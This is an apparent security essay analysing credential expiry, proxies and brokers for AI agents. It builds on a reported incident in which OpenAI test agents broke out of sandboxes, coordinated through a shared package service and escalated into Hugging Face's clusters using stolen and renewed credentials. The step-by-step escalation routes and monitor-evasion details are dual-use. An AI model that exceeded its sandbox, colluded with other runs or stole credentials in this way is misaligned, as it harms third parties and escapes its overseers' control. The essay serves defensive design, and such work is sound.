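By 19 July agents were also spreading beyond Artifactory. OpenAI had installed this service to keep its research containers away from the internet, but it gave agents a better foothold than any of those containers did. Some agents used a publicly known operating-system flaw to break out of one of Artifactory's own containers and take over the machine it ran on. From there they moved through the surrounding cluster, the group of machines that ran the research containers. According to Willison's timeline, they could do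 this partly because service accounts had too many permissions. Agents became administrators of the cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store, including Artifactory keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started.

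Each of the 22 accounts was a separate way back in and could survive a change of signing key, so responders had to remove them all. They also had to replace the key, because it would have kept working after the accounts were removed. Removing an account may not have cut off access immediately. JFrog later disclosed that a deleted user's credentials could remain valid for a short period under some conditions. In the time model, this delay is part of P.

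OpenAI did not assume it had found everything, so it started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. At first it denied research workloads all outbound network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, then removed the service from the research container environment. Two weeks earlier, in early July, it had interrupted its cyber evaluations for about two days to keep Artifactory in use. A wider redesign of the research network followed the removal.

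### What the network rules stopped

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent could have changed any restriction inside the virtual machine, so the block suggests that OpenAI was enforcing this one somewhere the agent did not control. That is good evidence for placing network rules outside the runtime. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

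OpenAI also reports that the incident did not affect customer data or its products. If so, the separation between its research and production systems held as well.

The rules on direct traffic worked as OpenAI had designed them to, and the agents left through a destination that the rules allowed. If a runtime can make a service with internet access act for it, the runtime can reach the internet too. A list of the addresses that a container may contact therefore understates how far an intruder in it can get. The list also has to include everything that the permitted services can reach, and everything reachable from there. OpenAI similarly concluded that a ban on direct internet access was insufficient when workloads could reach and exploit shared services.

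Sources disagree about whether OpenAI should have known this beforehand. OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities and coordinated in ways it had not expected. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the case "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach one component with network access. Sandbox designers have assumed for decades that somebody will eventually break out.

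Horatau has the stronger case on the access design. The message board required only a shared credential and a service that did not separate its users, not a vulnerability. OpenAI could not have known which flaws its agents would find in Artifactory, but ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws, so it was reasonable to expect a capable model to try this on the few systems it could reach. The coordination was harder to foresee in April, but an internal team had seen it by the end of May.

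A package service can be built so that breaking into it does not give access to the internet. One machine, which the agents cannot reach, downloads approved packages from the public registries. A second machine, which has no outside connection and which agents cannot write to, receives copies and serves them to the containers. An intruder would have to break into the second machine to pass notes between runs, and even then would have no route to the internet. The drawback is that an agent whose task depends on an unapproved package must either wait for approval or fail. The first agents to misuse Artifactory in May were in that position, with tasks that depended on files they could not get.

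## Hugging Face, July 2026: temporary credentials that could be renewed

The agents that left OpenAI's sandbox in July were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might be storing those solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents had broken in, reported that the intruders had collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a detailed timeline. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) traces the credentials through that timeline and quotes much of it. Delinea sells access-management software, so it has an interest in treating the intrusion as a credentials problem, but OpenAI's report supports most of the details.

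Hugging Face uses programs called workers to process the datasets that users upload. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 workers and went from a single worker to administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours. This fits the times Delinea takes from the timeline, in which an agent read its first cluster token on a worker at 10:10 UTC on 11 July and agents had administrator rights on two clusters by 22:43. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a worker to 16:07, which would mean that agents gained administrative access even faster.

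The harm was small for an intrusion this deep. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the tests, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. Every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The harm was therefore probably limited more by what the agents were looking for than by what their access allowed.

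### User tokens exposed in public

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts behind them had write access, then posted the tokens to the message board in Artifactory, where agents in other test runs could retrieve them. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, one on the 13th and six on the 26th.

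These tokens are the incident's strongest evidence for making credentials expire. The agents did not break into the owners' computers, so they had no foothold from which to renew the tokens. The owners presumably did not know that the tokens were public, or they would have revoked them. In the time model, D had no limit and the tokens worked for the whole of R, their remaining life. No broker at OpenAI could have made the tokens useless, but expiry would have done so without anyone needing to notice the exposure.

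Lifetime also determines how many such tokens there are to find. If people expose tokens at a steady rate λ and nobody revokes them, the number of exposed tokens that still work at any moment is

$$N = \lambda \times \bar{R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average remaining life at the moment of exposure. Suppose a service's users expose ten new tokens a month, each on the day they create it. With a one-year lifetime, an agent searching the internet could find about 120 working tokens at any time. With a 30-day lifetime it could find about ten, and with a one-hour lifetime there would usually be none.

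Expiry might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI does not give the ages of the 14 tokens, so some might have been new enough to work even with a 30-day lifetime. The agents combined exposed tokens with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset, so an agent without the tokens might have tried to register its own account. Expiry would still have protected the owners of the 14 accounts.

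### Renewal from a compromised worker

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to disclose its environment variables. These contained cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The agent did not have to run any commands on the worker to get them.

Agents had earlier tried to make a worker fetch its machine's cloud credentials over the network, but a list of allowed addresses blocked every attempt. The list covered only network requests, and no equivalent check covered files on the worker.

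Later that day agents ran their own commands on workers. Hugging Face's containers could reach the local address that issues a machine's cloud credentials, so an agent in a worker could get temporary credentials belonging to the underlying machine, which had more permissions than the worker. When those credentials expired, the agent could request new ones.

With the machine's identity, agents could also ask the cluster for tokens belonging to other service accounts on it. They chose the accounts of a service that attaches storage to containers. These accounts could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and each token lasted 24 hours. Renewal therefore gave the agents wider permissions than they started with, as well as more time.

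The credentials' lifetimes made little difference. Agents took full control of a machine at about 19:53 on 11 July, and the last action in Hugging Face's logs is from 14:14 on 13 July, a little over 42 hours later. Two consecutive 24-hour tokens would have covered that period, as would 43 one-hour tokens, which a script can easily request. The access lasted until somebody noticed and shut it off, as the time model predicts when a thief can renew credentials from the foothold.

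Hugging Face has since blocked all containers from reaching the address that issues machine credentials. Delinea, which sells access products, considers this the most effective single change available anywhere in the chain. Its judgement is credible because, as it points out, the change is a configuration setting and requires no purchase.

Six minutes after taking control of the machine, an agent used a database password with no expiry date to log in to an internal database. Hugging Face found no changes to the data and no sign of bulk copying. Changing the password every hour would probably not have prevented the login, since an agent in control of the machine could have read the new password.

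### 136 keys in one place

Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, agents used their new tokens to read the cluster's stored secrets. One entry held 136 keys, and permission to read the entry gave access to all of them. Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards, on that day and the next, to this entry.

In the graph from the first section, the entry adds 136 arrows at once. They lead to systems including databases, the company's messaging platform, several cloud accounts and dozens of outside services. If Hugging Face had divided the keys so that each service could read only its own, the agents would probably have got a few at a time and had to break into more services to collect the rest.

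Two of the keys were especially powerful. One belonged to a broker that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters, and it gave full administrator rights on all of them. An agent used it to get a list of about 54 destinations, and became administrator of two clusters within one second. Like the shared login at OpenAI, this single credential also made it hard to tell which cluster a request came from.

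Hugging Face says, according to Delinea, that the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI confirms only administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged container in another. Hugging Face's wider estimate is probably more accurate because it can see its own clusters' logs.

The agents also recovered a signing key and used it to make their own identity tokens. These were short-lived and correctly signed, so inspecting them could not have exposed the agents. Hugging Face had seen such tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. A month later, OpenAI reported that one agent had used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. OpenAI's account is more specific and draws on its agents' records, so the signing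 key seems to have allowed more damage than Hugging Face first thought. Hugging Face has replaced the key.

### Network rules that opened with a key

Hugging Face kept its code repositories behind a virtual private network, or VPN, which lets approved devices reach internal systems from outside. Someone who stole only a credential for the repositories could not have reached them. The same kind of segmentation kept the intruder in the first section's example from using stolen keys.

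However, the VPN admitted any device that presented a valid key, and the agents found one among the cluster's secrets. They used it to enrol a container they had taken over at Modal, a cloud-computing company, where a customer was running a CyberGym application that required no login. The container could then reach internal systems as if it belonged to Hugging Face. Early on 13 July, agents downloaded four private repositories through the VPN. One agent also changed a private repository and started its automated build process, but the change was never released.

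To get the code, the agents had needed a network path and a credential for the repositories. According to OpenAI's log, they found a private key for the repositories at 19:32 on 11 July and extracted the VPN key at 20:18, both from Hugging Face's stored secrets. The same set of permissions protected both keys, so an attacker who gained those permissions could get past both controls, even though the controls looked independent.

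Okta's address restriction did not have this weakness, because the Drift intruders could not copy a network address, whereas at Hugging Face an agent could copy the right to an internal one.

The VPN key was also reusable, and the agents enrolled devices 181 times over the whole intrusion. Hugging Face had meant the key for automated build machines, which start and stop often, so a reusable key was convenient. A single-use key would have allowed one enrolment, and a key that expired after an hour would have stopped most of the later enrolments unless the agents had returned to the secrets store for a replacement.

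Tailscale, which makes the VPN, accepts that safer defaults could have reduced the risk. It also recommends workload identity federation, in which a machine proves its identity through the platform it runs on instead of storing a key. With federation, an agent controlling an approved build machine could still have joined the network from there. But enrolling a container at another company would have been much harder, and the secrets store would have held no VPN key.

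### One agent that got no further

In a counter-example from OpenAI's report, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, got into a different worker by repeating a method that another agent had already used. It obtained the same general kind of temporary machine credentials that had been the first step toward wider access elsewhere. They let it read information about that machine and the worker on it, but the cluster denied its attempts to list the rest of the cluster's contents or read the cluster's secrets.

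The credentials were still valid and the agent had an open path to the cluster, but it was refused because the credentials allowed only a limited set of actions. The refusal took effect at once and did not depend on anyone noticing the intrusion.

This was one agent, and it did not run on the most persistent model. The internal research model behind most of the intrusion appears to have started with similar machine credentials and got around their limits by requesting tokens for other service accounts. The GPT-5.6 agent may not have tried that. Any assessment of a credential's scope therefore has to include the other credentials its holder can request. With those included, the machine credentials gave much broader access than their direct permissions did.

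### Finding out what to revoke

Based on the timeline, Delinea reports that Hugging Face's monitoring correctly connected the signs of the attack but failed to escalate them. In the time model, this adds to W, the delay before deciding to act, as it did at OpenAI. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

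The company then had to work out which credentials the agents had touched. It used language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are publicly available, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from reaching an outside company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Each extra day of analysis adds a day to P for every stolen credential not yet identified.

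Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which left part of the work to people who couldn't know whether the agents had accessed their accounts.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two. Willison, summarising a later talk by OpenAI, describes the credentials as already revoked, without limiting this to two. The exchange also helped the two companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

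### Whether expiry is too slow

An obvious objection to short lifetimes is that an agent can do a great deal before even a short-lived credential expires. The busiest day of the intrusion gives a rough measure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the reconstructed actions, with 7,677 on 11 July. The five daily counts add up to 17,613, which matches the total on the replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Spread evenly over the day, the figure for 11 July gives

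$$\frac{7{,}677}{24} \approx 320 \text{ actions in 60 minutes}, \qquad \frac{7{,}677}{96} \approx 80 \text{ actions in 15 minutes}$$

The pace varied, so some quarter hours must have contained well over 80 actions. But most actions in the attack as a whole failed (Fortune, 2026). Both figures combine the work of several agents, so they do not measure what one agent could do with one credential.

Even so, 80 actions are more than enough for the entire escalation, which Delinea reduces to twelve steps, ten of which consisted of reading something. An agent that already knew the route could go through it several times within a 15-minute lifetime. Some of the most damaging steps took hardly any time. The agents got 136 keys from one entry and administrator rights on two clusters in a second, and no credential useful for real work could expire fast enough to prevent either.

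However, the agents did not know the route when they started. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they took twelve and a half hours to get from the first cluster token to administrator rights on the two clusters. A 15-minute credential would have expired about 50 times. If the agents had been unable to renew it, each expiry would have interrupted their search and forced them to break in again. Expiry failed to stop them mainly because they could get new credentials through their foothold, and less because they were fast.

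Speed and renewal are connected, though, because once one agent had worked out a method, others could find it on the message board and repeat it. Later agents would need far less time with each credential than the first, so expiry protects least against a group of agents that share what they learn.

Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Delinea stresses that a slower, human attacker could also have exploited the main permission errors. Both can be right, because a person might have needed weeks to find the same twelve steps and might have given up, while agents could make thousands of failed attempts over a weekend. The remedy in access design is largely the same for both kinds of attacker, since neither can take a path that the permissions do not allow.

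Expiry does limit reuse later and elsewhere, and the agents did a lot of both. They posted a production credential to the message board, where a separate test run picked it up. They also encrypted stored secrets and copied them into public repositories for other runs to download. A week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face credentials were still in an outside account. A one-hour credential would soon have become useless in each of these places, unless its new holder could renew it.

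The effect of a shorter lifetime therefore differs by credential.

| Credential | Would a one-hour lifetime have helped? | More direct limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed user tokens | Yes, unless an agent found them within the hour | Narrower permissions |
| Temporary machine credentials | Not on the machine, where agents could renew them | Blocking containers from the address that issues them |
| Service-account tokens | Little, because agents could request more | Restricting who can request tokens, and for which accounts |
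| Broker's shared credential | Hardly, because agents gained administrator rights at once | A separate credential with fewer rights for each cluster |
| Signing key | Not if only the tokens were short-lived | Keeping the key in a service that signs on request |
| VPN key | Partly, by stopping later enrolments | Single use, or no stored key |

Hugging Face cannot simply refuse to issue a second credential, because a worker that processes a large dataset may need access for longer than an hour. It can instead let a service outside the worker decide, and have that service renew access only while the job is running and only for that job's data. An agent inside the worker could still use the current credential and ask for another during the job, but it could not get credentials for the machine, for another service account or for a job that had ended.

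## Anthropic's Claude products: keeping credentials outside the sandbox

At Hugging Face, an agent that controlled a worker could read some credentials there and request others. Anthropic has built several Claude products so that an intruder in the agent runtime would find few credentials worth copying. Requests leave the runtime without the credential that the outside service expects, and a proxy (a program that relays network requests) adds it on the way. The proxy is therefore a broker that makes the call itself.

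Anthropic adopted this design for Managed Agents after an early version kept credentials in the same container as generated code. According to Anthropic, an attacker who got those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. One compromised session could therefore have led to many more.

### A git push

Claude Code on the web runs each coding session in its own virtual machine (VM) on Anthropic's servers. Programmers track changes to code with a tool called git, and many keep a project's shared copy on GitHub. A push sends changes from one machine to a branch (a line of development) in that copy.

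Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a proxy that handles all of a session's git traffic with GitHub. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a push goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the push command in the VM. Git sends the changes to the proxy with a credential that covers only this session.
2. The proxy verifies the session credential.
3. The proxy checks the operation. It refuses to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag that marks a release.
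4. The proxy replaces the session credential with the user's real GitHub token, which Anthropic stores on its own servers, and forwards the push.
5. GitHub checks the real token, applies the repository's own rules and accepts or rejects the push.

Someone who copied the session credential could do only what the proxy allows that session to do, and Anthropic makes the credential short-lived. An intruder who stays in the VM can keep using the proxy while the session lasts, but the design gives the VM no way to obtain the GitHub token.

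The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API, which programs use to read issues or post comments. It refuses requests for repositories the user has not attached to the session. This limit matters because the access behind the proxy can be much wider. In a test for Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a developer restricted Anthropic's GitHub app to four repositories but could still start sessions on others. A flaw in the proxy, or a stolen login to the user's Claude account, could therefore expose far more than one session's repositories.

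At launch in October 2025, the proxy allowed a session to push only to its configured branch, and Anthropic stated the same limit in an earlier version of its security documentation. The proxy no longer restricts which branches a push can update. Any limits now depend on the repository's branch rules on GitHub and the connected account's permissions, so a session can bypass any rule that the account can bypass.

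Suppose a project's maintainer, who can bypass its branch rules, asks Claude to fix a typo on a side branch. An agent that goes wrong could now push to the main branch, from which the project may release its software. GitHub would accept the push because the maintainer's token is valid. The proxy could have blocked it, because it tracked which branch the session was working on. Anthropic may have dropped this check because many ordinary tasks need more than one branch, but the decision now falls to GitHub, which can identify the token's owner but has no information about the task.

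### A tool call with a token in a vault

Managed Agents separates the sandbox from the control loop, the program that calls Claude and carries out the actions it chooses. Many of these actions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The OAuth tokens for these tools sit in a vault that neither the sandbox nor the control loop can read.

Suppose a company runs an agent that writes a daily digest of a user's Slack messages. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the company first stores the user's Slack token in a vault, together with the address of the Slack tool it belongs to, and names the vault when it starts a session. When Claude asks to read a channel, the request goes to a dedicated proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks in the session's vault for a credential that matches the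 tool's address, attaches it and makes the call. Only the result goes back to Claude. Anthropic also renews the Slack access token when it expires.

The vault is a store of refresh tokens like the one the Drift intruders copied, and an intruder who broke into it could do similar damage. Keeping the tokens there is still an improvement, because an intruder in the sandbox gets none of them. Revocation is also fairly quick, because Anthropic's service looks up credentials again at intervals during a session. Deleting a credential from the vault therefore cuts off running sessions without a restart. In the time model, P includes the wait for the next lookup.

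Anthropic's API does not return tokens stored in a vault. However, anyone with an API key for the same workspace (the area a team shares on Anthropic's platform) can attach the vault to a new session and have an agent use its tokens. A company therefore has to protect its workspace keys as carefully as the tokens themselves.

Command-line programs work differently because they usually read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces a feature that puts a meaningless placeholder in that variable instead of the key. The program includes the placeholder in its request where the key would go, and a proxy at the edge of the sandbox's network replaces it with the key. OpenAI offers the same arrangement for its hosted sandboxes.

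According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, a customer can limit the hosts for which the placeholder is replaced with the real key to a list of up to 16. The other setting replaces the placeholder on requests to any host the sandbox can reach. If the customer chooses that setting and also leaves the sandbox's network open, nothing limits which servers can receive the real key.

### Products that put a key in the runtime

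Not all of Anthropic's products keep credentials out of the runtime, and for some, this depends on how the user sets them up.

| Product | What the runtime may hold | Where the main credential stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, hosted by Anthropic | Session credential, and any key the user sets as a variable | Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Code on the web, hosted by the customer | Depends on the customer's setup | Depends on the customer's setup |
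| Managed Agents, tools | Placeholder or nothing | Vault |
| Managed Agents, git repositories | Possibly the repository's access token | Unclear |
| Claude Cowork | Session token with reduced permissions | User's computer, outside the VM |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Any key file the agent can read | User's computer |

In Managed Agents, Anthropic uses a git repository's access token to copy the code when it sets up the sandbox, then adds the token to git's connection settings. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but that doesn't establish whether the sandbox stores it. If it does, code running there could probably read the token, and only the token's scope and lifetime would limit how it could be misused.

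Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a VM on the user's own computer and leaves the user's credentials in the operating system's keychain, outside the VM. The VM gets a session token, which Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's own credentials. OpenAI's shared login did not allow such precise revocation.

Claude Code on a user's own computer gets the least protection of this kind. It stores its own keys in the keychain on a Mac, and on Linux in a file that only the user's account can open. But programs that Claude starts normally run under the same account, so this file permission does not keep them out. The optional sandbox for local commands allows reading by default and restricts writing and network access. The cloud credentials that Claude sent out in the February exercise were in an ordinary file on the employee's machine. Anthropic concluded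 that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have prevented this.

Users can also undo the protection in the hosted version by setting their own GitHub token as an environment variable. The token then passes into the VM unchanged, and any command there can read it.

### The network half

Anthropic combines these credential proxies with limits on outbound traffic. On a user's computer, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones. In hosted sessions, outbound internet traffic must also pass through a proxy outside the VM. A new environment's default list of allowed destinations has well over a hundred entries, including package registries, code hosts and cloud platforms, and the user can shorten it or add to it. Changes reach running sessions within about a minute,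 so an administrator who notices a problem can block a destination without waiting for those sessions to end.

Claude has full control of the hosted VM, so the proxy has to be outside it, like the outbound rules that held in OpenAI's sandbox. Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic expects two of them, which are enforced outside the VM's operating system, to keep working even if an agent takes full control inside the VM. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

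Anthropic argues that a sandbox must isolate both files and network. An agent with an open network can send out any key it finds, and an agent with free access to files can change the system to gain network access. Credentials and egress depend on each other in a similar way. A user's GitHub token might be able to change 40 repositories when the user has attached only one of them to the session.

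| | Open network | Named destinations only, including GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Real token in the runtime | An intruder can copy the token and change 40 repositories, even after the session | An intruder can change 40 repositories during the session |
| Real token behind the proxy | An intruder can change one repository and send its contents anywhere | An intruder can change one repository and send its contents only to named destinations |

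Egress rules alone leave all 40 repositories exposed, because they have to allow GitHub, which the agent needs for its work. If there is only a credential proxy, the attached repository is still exposed, though the other 39 are protected. Its contents may include private code and keys saved there by mistake.

A hosted session can also reach some destinations that are not on the list, because traffic to GitHub, connected MCP tools and hosts for which the user has stored a key takes routes that bypass it. Storing a key for a service therefore also opens a path to that service, even if the network settings would otherwise block it. At Hugging Face, one set of permissions similarly gave agents both a credential and the key to the private network.

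Claude Code has to communicate with Anthropic's API, so even the setting that disables network access leaves that one connection open. Anthropic warns that data may leave the VM through it.

### Theft and misuse

Keeping a credential outside the agent's runtime prevents an intruder in the runtime from stealing it. The intruder can still misuse the credential, but only through the runtime and the proxy, and only until the session ends, whereas a stolen credential can keep working after that. It also reduces cleanup, because responders do not have to replace a GitHub token that the VM never held.

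Whoever steers a coding session can still do a lot of harm. They can push bad code to the attached repository, and the push will look like the user's own work. Claude can also reply to comments on a proposed code change through the user's GitHub account, with the replies labeled as Claude's. In some repositories, such comments start automated jobs, including jobs that change a company's live infrastructure. Anthropic advises users to consider turning off automatic fixes for those repositories. One permitted comment may let an intruder in a sandbox reach a production system, and the proxy cannot detect that connection.

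An agent may be able to leak data through a permitted destination that serves many customers, by sending it to an account that somebody else controls. After an outside report of this problem in Cowork, Anthropic added a second proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token. This proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Anthropic accepted weaker enforcement in return for knowing where a request came from, since an agent that took over the VM might be able to disable the check.

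A credential kept outside the sandbox can still give an agent standing access. A key that a user stores for a hosted environment works in every session there, whoever started it, until somebody deletes it. Retiring the environment prevents new sessions, but sessions already running can still use the key. Managed Agents can also run on a schedule, with no person present. An agent that goes wrong can use the key whenever it runs, even though the key stays outside the runtime.

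For misuse within its permissions, Anthropic has to rely on people or on other models to notice that an action is wrong. People do this poorly when an agent asks often. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests added up. A newer setting called auto mode has a separate model review actions instead. Anthropic reports that it stops about 83% of actions that go beyond the task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent tries $k$ such actions and the reviewer's chance of missing each one is independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

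$$1 - 0.83^k$$

This probability passes one half at the fourth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that misses an action once will probably miss a close copy of it, but the formula shows why Anthropic treats the reviewer as one layer inside a sandbox. The proxy, by contrast, refuses access to an unattached repository however often an agent asks, unless the agent finds a flaw in the proxy.

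Anthropic reports that the standard components of its sandboxes have held up, but that parts it wrote itself have failed, including the proxy that enforced Cowork's list of destinations. Attackers and researchers elsewhere have tested the standard components for years, while a custom proxy has had almost no such testing when it is first used. Most of the evidence on these products comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting them well, though its account is more credible because it describes its own failures.

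### Costs and gains

Isolation has made some of the products easier to use. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox for Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask before each action within the sandbox's limits. Users who see fewer requests may read each one more carefully.

The redesign of Managed Agents also cut the median wait before a session began to respond by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%. Sessions started faster because the redesign took the control loop out of the container. Previously, every session had to wait for its container, even if it never ran any code. Now the control loop starts a container only when Claude needs it. The same change moved credentials out of reach, but the credential proxy did not cause the speedup, and the figures do not measure how much time the proxy adds to each tool call.

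The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the VM, so Claude could not respond if startup failed. Anthropic moved the control loop out of the VM and kept code execution inside, which let Claude respond and help fix the fault. The VM also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the VM live with their usual tools. In the time model, this may lengthen D for the kind of misuse that the proxy permits.

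To add a key to an encrypted request, the proxy has to end the encrypted connection, change the request and open a second connection to the destination. Programs in the runtime must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the destination's, and the proxy can read everything it decrypts. Some package managers do not work correctly behind the proxy for hosted Claude Code sessions. Anthropic gives Bun, a tool for JavaScript developers, as an example. When users store a key in a hosted environment, the service the key is for must also accept connections from the internet, because the requests come from Anthropic's network. This excludes many companies' internal systems.

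Scripts that expect a local key can break too. If a user relies on the GitHub proxy, the variables that normally hold a GitHub token contain only a placeholder. GitHub's command-line tool works with the placeholder for many operations, but a script that uses the variable in some other way gets a useless string. The proxy also blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, which some of the tool's most common commands need. Anthropic probably blocks it because GraphQL requests for every repository go to the same address, so the proxy would have to analyse each query to enforce its limits. A user frustrated by a broken script may paste in a real token, which puts a readable key back in the VM.

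Services that require signed requests are harder to support. AWS is the main example. A program that calls AWS does not send its secret key. It uses the key $k$ and the content of the request $m$ to calculate a signature, which in simplified form is

$$s = \text{HMAC}(k, m)$$

where HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can produce without the key. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results. A program that holds a placeholder $p$ would send $\text{HMAC}(p, m)$, and AWS would reject it. The proxy cannot repair the request by replacing text, because neither the placeholder nor the key appears anywhere in it.

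A proxy can support AWS by checking each request and then signing it itself, but someone has to build and maintain AWS's signing rules in the proxy, and do the same for every other service with its own signing scheme. A broker can instead issue the agent a temporary AWS key with narrow permissions and let the program sign its own requests. Existing software then works unchanged, but the runtime again holds a secret that an intruder can copy, so the key's lifetime and scope matter much more.

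## The Credential Broker for Agents proposal: issuing access task by task

Anthropic's proxies mostly protect existing credentials, such as a user's GitHub token, by keeping them away from the agent. A broker can also create a new credential for each piece of work and let the agent hold it briefly, as *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* proposes (Hartman, 2026). Under CB4A, an agent has no lasting credentials and requests access from a broker whenever it needs it. The broker either denies the request or issues a short-lived token that covers one kind of action on one service.

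Hartman teaches at the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. He submitted CB4A on 29 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He submitted it as an individual, and no IETF group had adopted it by late August. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless the author replaces them, which for this one meant 30 September. Hartman does not appear to have posted a second version.

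CB4A therefore has no official standing and is one proposal among many. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions to the IETF on agent identity and authorisation. A later one, which Sweeney submitted in July 2026, combines existing OAuth mechanisms so that agents never see the underlying tokens. CB4A is useful to study because it covers the whole path from an agent's first proof of identity to the log entry, and because Hartman lists eleven threats to it and the risk that remains after each defence.

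### Deciding and issuing

Hartman splits the broker into a policy decision point and a credential delivery point. The decision point approves or refuses each request and has no access to credentials. The delivery point can fetch credentials from a vault, but is supposed to issue a token only when it receives an approval signed by the decision point. The split follows the zero trust design of Rose and colleagues.

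The decision point reads requests from agents, any of which an intruder may be controlling, so it handles the most hostile input. It holds no secrets, so an intruder who finds a flaw in how it reads requests can't steal any from it.

| What the intruder controls | What Hartman expects the intruder to gain | What the intruder could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | The agent's identity until it expires | Request whatever the policy allows that agent, for as long as the foothold lasts |
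| The decision point | Approvals but no credentials | Approve any request from an agent the intruder also controls |
| The delivery point | Credentials, within the vault's access rules | Fetch credentials without any approval |
| Both components | Not specified | Fetch credentials and sign a matching approval for each |

Hartman is right that compromising one component does not yield the other. However, an intruder who controls the decision point and one ordinary agent can approve that agent's requests, and the delivery point will issue the tokens. The separation still helps, because the stored credentials stay in the vault and the intruder gets only short-lived tokens. Hartman also expects human consent to protect high-risk requests, but the decision point chooses which requests go to a person, and the delivery point checks only the decision point's signature. For the protection to hold,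 the delivery point would have to check the person's consent itself.

The delivery point is the more dangerous one to lose because it checks the signature on each approval, and an intruder who controls it can skip the check. Hartman rates this threat as critical. He requires the delivery point to erase each stored credential from memory as soon as it has made a token, and accepts that the credential must be there briefly. An intruder could still request more credentials from the vault instead of waiting for one to appear in memory. The vault could prevent this by checking the signed approval before releasing a credential, but Hartman does not require it to.

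Controlling both components helps an intruder hide more than it widens their access. If the intruder controls only the delivery point, the tokens it issues have no matching approvals, which an investigator could notice by comparing the broker's log with the records of the services that accepted the tokens. An intruder who controls both components can sign an approval for every token. Neither component controls the log, so the intruder cannot alter old entries, but new false ones would look normal.

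For a single user, Hartman lets all the components run on one computer and describes the trust model as identical to a large company's. That is hard to accept, because an intruder with administrator rights on that computer would control all of them.

### One request from start to finish

Hartman's example is an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance metrics from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket in Jira when something looks wrong, and tells the on-call team through Slack. Without a broker it would hold four long-lived credentials. Under CB4A, reading the metrics goes as follows:

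1. The agent gets an identity document that names its user and session and lasts an hour by default.
2. It sends the decision point a signed request naming the service, the action, the resource, the permissions and the lifetime it wants. The request also refers to the user's instruction and explains in a sentence why the agent needs access.
3. The decision point verifies the identity and compares the request with the rules for this agent and with its past behaviour. Reading metrics is low-risk, so the decision point approves it automatically. It would send a moderate-risk request to a person and refuse if nobody answered within five minutes. For a high-risk request, the person must also use a security key.
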